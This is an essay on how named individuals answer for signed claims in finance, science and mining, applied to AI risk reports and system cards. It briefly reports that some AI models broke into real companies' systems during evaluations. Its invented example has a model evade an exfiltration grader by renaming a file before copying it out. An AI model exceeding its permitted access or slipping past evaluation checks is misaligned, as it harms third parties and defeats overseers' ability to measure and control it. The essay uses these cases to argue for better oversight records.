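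The PRA applied this test to Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of the bank TSB, and fined him £81,620 in 2023. In April 2018 TSB had moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure that the company running the platform was ready, and had relied too much on its assurances. It did not accuse him of knowing that the move would fail. The officials who accepted BAE's work on the Nimrod in 2004 might have failed the same test. For an AI developer, the test would mean asking what an approver did to find out whether 80 participants were enough.

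In a 2019 letter, Barclays assured the FCA that Jes Staley, then its chief executive, had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had not drafted the letter, but he had confirmed its contents. The FCA decided that it was misleading, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on his holding senior posts in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million. His knowledge was easier to prove than Scrushy's because the letter concerned his own life and his emails to Epstein survived. An approver rarely has such direct knowledge of a technical claim.

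Regulators had already fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That was the first penalty for an individual under the regime, and there have been few since. This may be because managers have become more careful, because regulators struggle to build cases, or because regulators settle most problems privately. Most firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA evaluation said the regime had improved behaviour. But firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, and the survey could not show how they would have behaved without the regime.

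### Certifying an opinion

Research analysts at brokerages and investment banks advise clients on which shares to buy. In 2002, New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged companies that the bank was recommending to its customers. The bank could earn fees from these companies, so its analysts had a reason to speak well of them in public.

The SEC responded in 2003 with Regulation Analyst Certification, which requires analysts to certify in each research report that it accurately reflects their personal views about the companies and their shares. They must also certify whether any of their pay relates to the specific recommendations. If it does, the report must give the payment's source, amount and purpose and warn that it could influence the recommendation.

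In this certification, the analyst attests only that they believe the recommendation, not that it is correct. If an analyst honestly recommends a company that goes bankrupt the next day, the certification was still true, however poor the advice. If the analyst had secretly expected the company to go bankrupt, the certification would have been false, even if the shares had doubled and customers had made money.

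Proving what an analyst believed can be as hard as proving what Scrushy knew. It may be easier in practice because people often tell colleagues what they really think, as the Merrill Lynch analysts did by email. A regulator without such messages would have little evidence.

A similar statement would suit the parts of a system card that depend on judgement. Under the claim that a model gives no significant help with task X, the test designer could write: "This is my own view, and my bonus does not depend on the release date." Readers would then know that at least one informed person believed the claim, which "we" does not guarantee, though they would learn nothing more about whether it was true. The rule would also have exposed the missing answer in Anthropic's survey of its employees, because only the employee concerned could have certified that answer.

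## Scientific papers with hundreds of authors

An analyst who signs a share recommendation certifies only that they believe it. Scientists who sign a medical paper take on more, because each agrees to help resolve doubts about any part of the work. Editors wrote that rule for fairly small teams. Some physics papers now have thousands of authors, and physicists handle responsibility quite differently.

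### What an author agrees to

The ICMJE, whose guidance many medical journals follow, sets four criteria for authorship. An author has to meet all of them:

1. They contributed substantially to the design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. They drafted the paper or critically reviewed its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part get a proper investigation and an answer.

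Under the fourth criterion, authors don't have to understand everything in the paper. A statistician who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still make sure that somebody investigates a complaint about it. Authors should also know which co-authors are responsible for the other parts. The corresponding author, who deals with the journal, should remain available after publication to answer criticism and requests for data.

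Suppose the six people behind the invented sentence about task X had written a medical paper instead of a system card. The designer and the analyst would qualify as authors if they worked on the text and approved it. The person who ran the test collected the data, so the others should give that person a chance to review the draft and qualify too. The approver would probably not qualify, because general supervision isn't enough for authorship. A company that applied these criteria to a system card would have to name the approver separately.

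Many journals do not require authors to be accountable for the research as a whole. Resnik, Tyle and colleagues examined a random sample of 600 journals and found that 62.5% had an authorship policy. Of those, 84.8% had this requirement, or about 53% of the full sample. Journals in the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics were less likely to have a policy than those in biomedicine and the social sciences. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* warns that the ICMJE criteria are not always practical as research becomes more complex and draws on more disciplines.

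Bovens's doubts about making every member answer for the whole group apply here too. When a paper has 500 authors, each can reasonably expect somebody else to investigate a complaint, whereas five authors can agree on who will do it.

### Contributors and guarantors

Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, wanted to abandon authorship. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), he, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued that authorship suited papers with one author, but that with larger, more specialised teams, readers could no longer tell who deserved credit for a paper or who was responsible for it.

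They proposed that journals list everyone who had contributed, including people normally named only in the acknowledgements, and print what each had done. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who would have made a substantial contribution, overseen and double-checked the work, and agreed to answer for all of it before and after publication.

The proposal calls for two lists, one of the people who get credit for the work and one of the people accountable for it. The contributor lists in some AI companies' technical reports cover only credit.

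Medical editors adopted part of the idea. When Rennie first put it to the ICMJE in 1996, the committee agreed that journals could ask authors to specify their contributions, but kept the category of author. It now strongly encourages journals to have a policy on describing contributions, but concedes that this doesn't settle how much work makes someone an author. The *BMJ* also asks for a guarantor.

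### Fourteen kinds of work

Many journals now describe contributions with CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which dates from 2014 and became an American national standard in 2022. It has 14 roles:

- For planning and support: conceptualization, methodology, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition and resources.
- For data and results: investigation, data curation, software, formal analysis, validation and visualization.
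- For the text: writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it.

Under CRediT, the designer of the task X trial would be credited with conceptualization and methodology, the person who ran the test with investigation, the analyst with formal analysis, and the drafter with writing the original draft. The reviewer would be credited with reviewing and editing even if they only corrected punctuation. If they had recalculated the results, they could also claim validation, which would be useful for readers to know. CRediT has no role for approving or guaranteeing a document.

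The larger omission is that CRediT records who did each kind of work on a paper, but not which claims they worked on. If a system card reported 30 trials and listed five people under formal analysis, a reader could not tell which of them had analysed a given trial. The developer could fill in CRediT's 14 roles separately for each trial, which would mean up to 420 entries, though many would be blank or identical.

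### How accurately people fill in the forms

Contribution statements are reliable only if people report their work accurately. In *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions*, Bates, Anić and colleagues (2004) used published contributions to count the authors at three medical journals who did not meet the ICMJE criteria. The share was about 21% at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 10% at the *BMJ* and less than 1% at *JAMA*. The journals used different forms, and *JAMA* told authors which boxes they needed to tick to qualify. *JAMA*'s authors are unlikely to have been so much more deserving, and some of them probably ticked what the form required.

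Vesna Ilakovac and colleagues tested the forms more directly in *Reliability of Disclosure Forms of Authors' Contributions* (2007). They had corresponding authors at a Croatian medical journal describe their own contributions twice, and more than two-thirds changed at least one answer. One changed answer may not matter much, but these people were describing their own recent work, and describing a colleague's accurately is harder.

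Files can be better evidence of who wrote what than people's memories. Many physicists and mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting system, and define personal shortcuts in it. Researchers have used these shortcuts to work out who wrote which section of a paper. A developer could keep the editing history of a system card for the same purpose. The history would show who typed a sentence, though that person may have been following someone else's instructions.

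### Thousands of names at CERN

ATLAS and CMS are collaborations that run separate detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each normally lists its roughly 3,000 authors on every physics paper. In 2015 they combined their data to measure the mass of the Higgs boson, and the resulting paper had 5,154 authors. The names and institutions filled 24 of its 33 pages.

ATLAS (2020) explained how it assigns authorship in a statement to a working group on how physicists get recognition. A result depends on the people who built and calibrated the detector and wrote the software, as well as those who did the final analysis. ATLAS therefore regards all its members as "equal shareholders" in the data and lists them alphabetically. Members stay on the list for a year after they leave. Many members are probably not authors by the ICMJE's standards, since thousands of physicists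 can't all have drafted or critically reviewed each paper.

ATLAS keeps internal records of who did what. A note with each publication describes the analysis team's contributions, and a database lists the roles that members have held. Only members can see these records. ATLAS opposes publishing the notes because the credit would go to those who did the last step rather than to people who did equally necessary technical work. It also decided against letting small groups publish certain technical papers under their own names, partly because members might quarrel over who should be listed as an author.

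These are objections to dividing credit in public. ATLAS could still give outsiders an address for questions about a particular analysis, or show the internal notes to an investigator.

Before a physics paper leaves ATLAS, it goes through several stages:

1. The leaders of a working group appoint contacts for the analysis and editors for the paper.
2. The analysts usually settle their methods before looking at the part of the data where a signal would appear, so that they can't adjust the methods to produce one.
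3. A Publications Committee appoints an editorial board, which questions the analysts and reviews the draft.
4. The whole collaboration can comment on the draft.
5. The collaboration's leaders approve the paper, and it goes to a journal for outside review.

CMS has a similar procedure. ATLAS admits that its own can be "long and sometimes painful" and may discourage unusual methods. But the procedure also stops weak claims. In April 2011 somebody leaked an internal note in which a few ATLAS physicists reported a possible sign of the Higgs boson at a mass of about 115 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The collaboration had not reviewed or approved the note, and the signal did not appear when ATLAS later analyzed more data.

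When a collaboration publishes a mistake, its elected leaders may have to answer to the other members, whoever made the error. In 2011 OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Some members had declined to sign the paper. The team later found a badly connected optical cable, and a neighbouring experiment measured a normal speed. OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator resigned in March 2012 after a divided vote on their leadership.

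Collective responsibility suits ATLAS and CMS partly because each can check the other's results. Before they combined their data, ATLAS had measured the Higgs boson's mass as 125.36 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.41 GeV, and CMS as 125.02 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.30 GeV. The difference of 0.34 GeV is smaller than their combined uncertainty of about 0.5 GeV. A reader who doubted either number could compare it with the other without knowing which of 3,000 people had calculated it.

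The check can fail because the experiments share an accelerator and rely on much of the same theory and simulation software. Both can also produce misleading results by chance at the same time. In December 2015, both reported more photon pairs than expected around 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the particle that might be responsible, but the excess had disappeared by the following August, when the experiments had much more data.

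A system card usually lacks this kind of check. METR or the UK AI Security Institute may test the same model, but with less time and access than the developer, and nobody outside the company repeats most of the tests. The developer also has a product to sell. When only one team has made a measurement, it matters more that readers can question someone about it.

### Whether anyone can vouch for the whole

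The philosophers Quill Kukla, Bryce Huebner and Eric Winsberg doubt that some research can have a guarantor at all. In a series of papers that includes *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (2014), they discuss projects that divide the work among specialists in different fields and places, with nobody able to oversee all of it. Large medical trials and climate models are typical examples. Their argument has roughly these steps:

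1. No participant has the expertise to assess every part of the project.
2. Participants must make judgements that no protocol can settle in advance, such as whether a borderline patient has recovered.
3. Reasonable people make these judgements differently, depending partly on which kind of mistake they think is worse and on their own interests.
4. The judgements affect one another, so the reliability of the result depends on how they combine.
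5. To vouch for a result, a person must be able to justify the judgements behind it.
6. Therefore, nobody can vouch for the result as a whole.

Step 4 makes this more than a complaint about large teams. Suppose that on the trial of task X, six of the 40 people who had the model dropped out, and the analyst counted them as failures. Nobody dropped out of the other group. The designer had also set a strict pass mark, which narrowly excluded four people with the model and one without it. The gain from using the model, in percentage points, depends on both decisions:

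| | Dropouts count as failures | Analyst leaves dropouts out |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass mark | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| Looser pass mark | 15.0 | 22.1 |

The designer and the analyst could each defend their own choice, but together the two choices turned a 22-point gain of borderline statistical significance into a 7.5-point gain that looks like chance. If each person answered only for their own part, neither would have to mention the combined effect.

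But someone with the data could produce the table without being an expert on either decision. Analysts call this a sensitivity analysis, and it weakens the argument wherever people can reverse a choice and recalculate. With 20 such choices there are over a million combinations, so someone would have to select the ones that matter. A sensitivity analysis also can't recover information nobody collected, such as how people the designer never recruited would have done.

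Step 5 sets a high standard for vouching. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors and argued that scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they can't check. A scientist working alone also depends on the people who made the instruments and software. If vouching required personally justifying every choice, hardly anyone could vouch for any modern experiment.

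One alternative is to divide responsibility, so that each specialist answers for one part and somebody answers for how the parts fit together. In the invented trial, that person would ask whether the designer's and the analyst's choices favored the same result. The ICMJE similarly asks authors to know who is responsible for each part.

Another is a guarantor of process, who would promise that the specialists had told one another about their assumptions, that somebody had tested how far the conclusion depended on them, and that questions would reach the right person. One individual could keep that promise, even on a very large project. It is also close to the ICMJE's fourth criterion, which requires authors to get questions resolved but not to know all the answers. The guarantor might check only that meetings took place and ignore what people said in them, as happened with the Nimrod. Requiring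 the guarantor to write down which assumptions they compared, and what they found, would make this harder.

Kukla, Huebner and Winsberg want accountability to rest on a description of how the collaboration works, including the participants' interests and how these might influence their choices. For example, if a contract laboratory hopes for more work from a developer, readers would learn more from a sentence saying so than from another CRediT role. However, participants may not recognise or admit all their biases.

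The argument is weaker for one AI company than for dozens of hospitals, because the company can instruct its employees to explain their choices to one another. It becomes stronger when the company uses outside laboratories or has another developer's model grade answers.

### The 2012 paper on signing forms

Even five authors may be unable to vouch for one another's data. In a 2012 paper that was later retracted, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman used three studies to link honesty to signing at the top of a form.

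The third study used 13,488 forms on which customers of an American car insurer reported their mileage. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more. Higher mileage could raise a customer's premium, so the researchers took this as a sign of honesty.

*Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, a 2020 paper by Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, reported a failed attempt to reproduce one of the laboratory studies. The team included the five original authors and posted the old data online. They noticed that the two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form, more than six times the supposed effect of signing. They suggested that the company might not have assigned customers to the groups at random.

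Anonymous researchers who downloaded the file found a worse explanation, which they published in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog where three behavioural scientists examine published research. In the file, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People often round large numbers, but the new odometer readings showed no sign of rounding. Half the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in one font and half in another, and those in the second font looked like copies of those in the first with small random numbers added. Data Colada concluded that somebody had fabricated the data.

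The bloggers could not tell from the spreadsheet who had fabricated the data. Ariely had told them that he was the only author in touch with the insurer, so they thought it could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory, or someone at the company. When Mazar received the file from Ariely in 2011, she noticed that the effect ran in the wrong direction and asked him about it. He replied that he had mixed up the labels while preparing the file, and she switched them back. Her question was sensible, but his answer did not lead her to discover the fabrication.

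Ariely denies fabricating anything. The insurer, The Hartford, told NPR in 2023 that it had supplied records for about 6,000 cars, but the published study had more than 20,000. In 2024 Ariely said that an investigation by his employer, Duke University, had found no evidence that he falsified data or knowingly used false data, but had concluded that he should have done more to prevent the publication of faulty data. By his account, then, he was responsible for the data and at fault for not checking them well enough, even though nobody had shown that he made them up.

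The journal published *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* on 13 September 2021. The notice cited Data Colada's evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

Two years later, the bloggers alleged in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) that a different person had tampered with the paper's first study. The study had 101 participants, and Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data. Eight entries in the spreadsheet were duplicates or out of order, and they strongly favoured the hypothesis. An Excel file also stores the order in which the program calculates formulas, and moving a row doesn't change that order. The bloggers inferred from this order that somebody had moved several participants by hand from one group to another.

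Gino denies wrongdoing. She told Harvard's investigators that she or her research assistants might have made honest mistakes, or that someone with access to her files might have tampered with them. The investigators did not find these explanations convincing. Even when only one author handles a dataset, assistants who aren't named on the paper may have worked on it.

The journal's standard contribution categories, such as "performed research" and "analyzed data", don't require authors to specify which study they worked on. If the paper had named whoever obtained and prepared each dataset, investigators would have known where to start. But names alone would not have exposed the problem, because outsiders found it only after the authors posted the data.

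### Asking Gino's co-authors who had the data

Harvard placed Gino on leave in June 2023 and asked for several of her papers to be retracted. Her many other publications then came under suspicion, including some for which she had collected no data. Six of her co-authors, including Bazerman, set up a website called Many Co-Authors to find out which papers used data she had collected.

Many Co-Authors covered 138 papers and asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors whether she had been involved in collecting the data for each study they had worked on with her. If a co-author answered "yes" or "don't know", it also asked whether they had ever had the raw data and whether they still had what they would need to reproduce the results.

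By the time the site opened that November, 111 of the 143 co-authors had completed the questionnaire, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Business School Professor Francesca Gino’s Research Collaborators Launch ‘Many Co-Authors Project’* (2023). The project listed 56 papers for which Gino had been involved in data collection. For about 34 of them (around 60%), none of the co-authors who responded had the raw data. Those co-authors could no longer check the results they had put their names on, and in some cases never could have.

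In *Living #105*, Desai (2024) reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all five experiments in the only paper they had published together. Desai had never had the raw data for any of them and could not reproduce the results, and she was still trying to obtain the data. By contrast, on the Many Co-Authors page *Living #4*, three co-authors agreed that Gino had not been involved in data collection for any of their three studies. An allegation about data Gino handled elsewhere therefore gives readers much less reason to doubt the data in those studies.

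Protecting such people was one of the project's main purposes. Uri Simonsohn, an organiser and Data Colada blogger, said in Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* that he was worried about junior researchers who had collected their own data. The magazine compared them with the former students of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist. A committee found fraud in 55 of his 137 publications, and ten dissertations he had supervised contained fraudulent data that he had provided.

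The answers are weaker evidence than a record made at the time would have been. The Many Co-Authors project published them without vetting. People had to remember work from years earlier, and they had a reason to say that somebody else had handled the data. One co-author told The Harvard Crimson that the project seemed to be "bullying people into participating", because the site showed who had not replied and readers might take that as a sign of guilt. Gino objected that the organisers had kept the project from her for months, and her lawyer called it a "witch hunt". Simonsohn was also a defendant in the lawsuit she had brought against Harvard and Data Colada.

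Gino also complained that the project audited only her papers. *So you've found research fraud. Now what?* has some sympathy with this point and asks why journals don't routinely record which co-author collected the data and who has access to it. Problems also turned up in other people's work. Juliana Schroeder, one of the organisers, found some in her own papers and acknowledged that she had not checked the data herself. She suspected that a research assistant had made a mistake. Gino had given Harvard the same explanation, as the journalist Daniel Engber noted in a passage quoted by iSchools.

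Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight of her remaining claims, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she has asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim, for breach of contract.

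A journal could have gathered most of the project's information at submission by asking who collected each study's data and who else had the original files. AI developers could ask the same two questions about each test in a system card.

### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Several papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and journals quickly objected. The ICMJE now bars chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Humans are responsible for everything they submit, including any text or analysis that an AI system produced.

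The reason is accountability. A model can analyse data and draft a paper, which covers much of the first two criteria. But it can't take responsibility for ensuring that questions about the work are investigated, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time someone finds an error.

A human co-author who dies or leaves science cannot answer questions either. But they accepted responsibility when the paper appeared, and they had a reason to be careful because they expected to be around afterwards.

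The ICMJE also requires authors to disclose how they used AI. Help with writing belongs in the acknowledgements, while the use of AI to collect data, analyse it or make figures belongs in the methods. Under this rule, a developer whose model reviewed its own safety assessment would describe the review as part of its method, not treat the model as another signatory. If the model's analysis was too long or difficult for anyone to check, the employee responsible for it would face the problem Kukla, Huebner and Winsberg described. That employee could honestly vouch only for how the team had used the model and which parts of its work somebody had tested.

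## Mining reports with a named person for each part, and the same method applied to an AI risk claim

When a Canadian mining company publishes an estimate of how much gold it has found, it must name a professional who prepared or approved the information. If it files a full technical report, it must also state who is responsible for each part. Securities regulators introduced these rules after a fraud in which laboratories accurately measured samples that somebody had tampered with.

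### The Bre-X fraud

In the mid-1990s Bre-X Minerals, a small Calgary company, reported one of the largest gold deposits ever found, at Busang in Indonesian Borneo. It was worth about C$6 billion at its peak. In 1997 a prospective partner, Freeport-McMoRan, drilled its own holes next to Bre-X's and found hardly any gold. Bre-X had inflated its reserves with adulterated samples, according to 911Metallurgist's *National Instruments NI 43-101 Technical Reports*.

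Anyone who checked only the laboratory's figures would have found nothing wrong. They also needed to ask who had handled the rock between the drill and the laboratory. Exploration companies normally cut each rock core lengthwise and keep half for later tests, but Bre-X had crushed most of its core whole, so little was left to retest.

In 2007 an Ontario judge acquitted John Felderhof, Bre-X's chief geologist, of insider trading and of authorising misleading news releases, and no court convicted anyone of the fraud itself.

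Canadian regulators responded to the scandal with National Instrument 43-101, which took effect in 2001 and introduced the "qualified person". OHS Insider's *National Instrument 43-101* describes this person as a gatekeeper who ensures that companies produce technical information properly and report it accurately.

### What a qualified person signs

The current rule, the Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2023), requires a qualified person to be an engineer or geoscientist with at least five years' relevant experience and to belong to a professional association that can suspend or expel them. Their experience must also suit the particular project. *Magazine Articles*, from the Canadian Institute of Mining, Metallurgy and Petroleum, says regulators have long had to explain that "qualified person" is not a licence or a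 designation. A geologist may be qualified to report on a gold mine but not on a lithium deposit, just as someone who can judge a model's hacking ability may be unable to judge its knowledge of biology.

A technical report consists of numbered items, such as drilling, mineral resource estimates and metallurgical testing (how well the metal can be extracted from the rock). Each qualified person files a signed certificate that states:

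- their name, address, occupation, qualifications and professional associations;
- the date and length of their latest visit to the property, if they made one;
- the items of the report they are responsible for;
- whether they are independent of the company, and any earlier involvement with the property;
- that they have read the rule and their part complies with it;
- that, to the best of their knowledge, their part contains everything needed to make it not misleading.

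Mining reports assign responsibility by chapter rather than by claim. One person may answer for dozens of sentences about drilling, but a reader with a question about them still knows whom to ask. No qualified person has to be a guarantor of the whole report. A consulting firm may sign the report for the qualified persons it employs, but each of them must still file a personal certificate.

At least one qualified person has to inspect the property, though a visit may not expose a fraud. Stock market analysts who toured Busang came away impressed. All the qualified persons must be independent when a company first reports a mineral resource, or when its total resources or reserves at least double. Companies with substantial mining revenue are usually exempt from the independence requirement. The company also has to keep the laboratory certificates, drilling logs and other supporting records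 for seven years.

The qualified person also signs a consent. If a company uses the technical report to support another document, such as a prospectus for investors, the qualified person must confirm that they have read that document and that it "fairly and accurately represents" their part of the report. An AI developer could easily adopt this rule. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had put a reassuring headline above worrying results. A consent rule would have required the analysts behind those results to read the headline and either accept it or object before publication.

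Qualified persons can't disclaim responsibility for their own parts, and regulators limit how far they may rely on others. A proposed new version of the form would let them rely on someone who is not a qualified person only for legal, political, environmental or tax matters. They would have to identify the source, how far they relied on it and which parts of the report it affects. A Canadian geologist who wants to use a metallurgist's conclusions needs a metallurgist who is also a qualified person, whereas an expert in an English civil case can use someone else's tests by disclosing who did them.

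An AI company could copy the certificate, but no professional association can expel an AI evaluator from the occupation, so an evaluator would risk less by signing than a mining expert does.

### Compliance with the rule

In 2013 Ontario's securities regulator published a review that checked 50 technical reports against the disclosure requirements. It found some non-compliance in 80% of them and major problems in 40%, although every report should have had named, certified professionals responsible for it. The review did not assess whether the estimates of metal in the ground were right.

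The Canadian Securities Administrators' *Proposed Repeal and Replacement of National Instrument 43-101* (2025) lists more recent problems. The regulators had seen inadequate accounts of data verification at every stage of mining projects. Many qualified persons checked the exploration and drilling data but wrongly assumed they did not have to verify other technical data, such as metallurgical results. Early economic studies were another area of "significant non-compliance", and some companies had to refile their reports.

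Mineral resource estimates were a more encouraging case. After regulators published a notice in 2020 describing common faults, they generally saw better explanations of how qualified persons had reached their figures. The reports had already named these people, so the improvement probably came more from the specific criticism than from naming.

Named experts can also disagree in public. In 2013 Strathcona Mineral Services, which had confirmed the Bre-X fraud, resigned from a large sampling test at Pretium Resources' gold project in British Columbia. About two weeks later Pretium disclosed that Strathcona thought the project had no valid gold resources, contrary to another consultancy's estimate. Pretium's shares fell sharply, but the test went on to produce more gold than the company had predicted. Investors had learned of a serious disagreement that the company might have hidden if it alone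 had signed the report, though they could not tell from the experts' names who was right.

The rule has not prevented fraud. In 2007 Southwestern Resources, a Vancouver company, withdrew its published results for a gold project in China because of false laboratory figures. Its former chief executive, a geologist, later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison.

It is hard to tell how often individuals are penalized for poor work that falls short of fraud. Ausenco, an engineering consultancy that advises mining companies, says in *Implications of some proposed changes to NI 43-101* that regulators discuss deficient reports with companies privately. It complains that, as a result, regulators' interpretation of the rule has drifted and companies are unsure how to comply. The secrecy also weakens deterrence, because geologists who never hear of a colleague being disciplined have less reason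 to fear it.

### The proposed revision

The Canadian Securities Administrators want to tighten the link between each person and their work. Under the draft, qualified persons would:

- describe how they verified the data for each item of the report;
- sign the report themselves, since a firm could no longer sign for them;
- complete at least one site visit before the company files, with no postponement for bad weather.

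Companies rarely used the weather exception, but those that did failed to file the updated report afterwards.

Regulators would also stop requiring technical reports from companies that own only a royalty (a share of another company's mining revenue), as they sometimes do now. A royalty company's qualified person usually can't see the mine owner's data or inspect the site, so the report contains little information. An outside expert who signed an AI company's risk assessment after reading only the published card would be in the same position.

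Goodmans' *Modernizing NI 43-101*, a law firm commentary, calls the package the most significant overhaul of the regime in more than a decade. Consultation closed in October 2025, and slides from British Columbia's regulator (BCSC, 2025) give 2026 or 2027 as the planned date for final publication. The old rule was evidently still in use in May 2026, when the Canadian Securities Administrators published *Proposed Amendments to National Instrument 43-101 Standards of Disclosure for Mineral Projects* (2026) to update the rule's references to takeover law.

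### A record for one AI claim

This invented example applies the mining method to a single sentence. A developer's risk report contains 12 claims, and claim 4 is "The model completed the task in 3 of 40 attempts." The task was to copy a marked file out of a simulated company network. The developer has decided to add safeguards if the model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts.

| Part of the record | Entry for claim 4 |
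|---|---|
| Evidence | Transcripts of all 40 attempts, the exact model version, and version 2 of an automatic grader written by Sorensen |
| Who ran it | Lindqvist |
| Who analysed it | Adeyemi, who calculated a success rate of 7.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 20% |
| Who checked it | Pruitt, who reread 5 of the 37 attempts marked as failures, chosen at random |
| Who accepts it | Marsh, the head of evaluations, as adequate for the release decision |
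| What they took on trust | That the grader recognises every successful copy, and that a contractor built the network as specified |
| Known limits | One simulated network, and two hours for each attempt |
| What depends on it | Claim 12, that the model needs no extra safeguards |

The record connects people to a particular claim and describes what they did, which a list of CRediT roles does not do. The entry on trust is the hardest to fill in honestly, because people often don't notice their assumptions, but it may also be the most useful. Lindqvist, Adeyemi and Marsh all relied on the grader, so their three names are not three independent checks of it. The Nimrod sign-offs had the same weakness.

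### Correcting the claim with evidence links alone

Suppose the grader proves faulty. It looked for the marked file under its original name, but in six attempts the model had renamed the file before copying it out. The grader counted those six successes as failures. An engineer who knows nobody's name, but has the links between claims and evidence, could correct the report as follows:

1. The engineer searches the records for version 2 of the grader and finds it under claims 4, 7 and 10.
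2. The engineer repairs the grader and runs it again on the stored transcripts. Claim 4 changes from 3 successes to 9, or 22.5%, while claim 7 stays the same.
3. The stored transcripts for claim 10 turn out to be missing, so the engineer marks that claim as unsupported until someone repeats the test.
4. The record for claim 4 shows that claim 12 depends on it. Since 22.5% is above the developer's limit of 20%, claim 12 is now false.

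Eight of the 12 claims need no attention. An outside reviewer with the same files could do all of this without interviewing anyone.

The links are only as reliable as the records behind them. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recounts how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions after some of its models broke into real companies' systems. The review missed a fourth incident, which the company found only when it examined sessions it had left out. Similarly, if someone had used the grader for claim 8 without recording it, the engineer's search would miss that claim.

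### What the names add

Adding the names does not speed up the search for the three claims or change the corrected figures, but it helps with other problems.

The engineer can ask the person who ran the test for claim 10 about the missing transcripts. If that person kept a copy, the developer doesn't have to repeat the test.

The engineer can also look at Sorensen's other work. Suppose Sorensen wrote a different grader for claim 9 and copied the faulty instruction into it. A search for version 2 of the first grader would miss claim 9, but a search for Sorensen's name would find it. Lawyers similarly used Annie Dookhan's signature to find the drug cases she had handled. An honest programming mistake, though, doesn't cast doubt on everything a person has done.

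Names also help to settle whether anyone was careless. Of the 37 supposed failures, 6 were really successes, and Pruitt reread 5 of the 37. A random sample of 5 would miss all 6 about 39% of the time, so it would be unfair to conclude from the miss alone that Pruitt did the check badly. Rereading 10 would have cut that chance to about 13%. If the developer told Pruitt to reread only 5, whoever chose that number has more to explain than Pruitt does.

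Finally, once the links have shown that claim 12 is false, somebody has to act on the correction, such as by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. Marsh accepted the original figure for the release decision, so Marsh is the obvious person to reopen that decision or take it to someone who can.

Most of this does not require publishing anyone's name. A staff number would be enough to find Sorensen's other graders, and a job title would identify whoever now holds Marsh's post. Only the question about the missing transcripts requires the developer to reach a particular person, and the developer can do that privately, which is also safer for staff.

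Names without links would be much less useful, because the developer would have to ask the people behind all 12 claims which grader they had used and rely on their memories. Medical authors' memories proved unreliable in Ilakovac's study.

The record should also include the objection itself. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew on 46 papers to list 16 things that a record of a defeater should cover, including how someone discovered the problem, which version of the system it affects, the expertise of the people involved, what risk remains after a fix, and what should cause a new review. They also want to preserve rejected objections and the replies to them. If a colleague had warned about renamed files in March and Sorensen had dismissed the warning, a record of that exchange would help the developer more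 than a note only that the grader was now fixed. Gohar and colleagues tried the format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

### How much work the records would take

A real risk report may contain several hundred claims. The figures below are rough assumptions for a report with 300 claims, not measurements.

| Approach | Assumed work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for every claim | 30 minutes for each of 300 claims | 150 hours |
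| The same, with an independent check | A further hour for each claim | 450 hours |
| Shared records for 30 tests | An hour for each test, plus 5 minutes to link each claim | 55 hours |
| Full records and checks for 20 decisive claims | 3 hours for each claim | 60 hours |

Checking takes longer than writing down who did what. The shared records take little time because many claims come from the same test, so the developer has to describe its transcripts, grader and staff only once. Combining the last two approaches would take a developer about 115 hours, or roughly three weeks for one person. It would take longer if staff wrote the records after finishing the report, since they would first have to find out what had happened.

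The developer could treat a claim as decisive if the approver would have decided differently had it been false. Claim 4 qualifies because the developer would have added safeguards if it were false, but a claim that the model writes slightly better poetry than its predecessor would not qualify.

The test can miss claims that back each other up. Suppose the approver would release the model as long as at least one of claims 4, 7 and 10 was true. None of the three would be decisive, because if one turned out to be false, the other two would still support the release. But all three depend on the same grader, so a fault in it could undermine all three. The developer should therefore also keep full records for any grader, dataset or assumption that several claims share.

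The approver should make the selection, because a drafter who wants the report finished could leave out an awkward claim. Before seeing the results, the approver should say which findings would change the decision, which would make it harder to dismiss a bad result as irrelevant afterwards.

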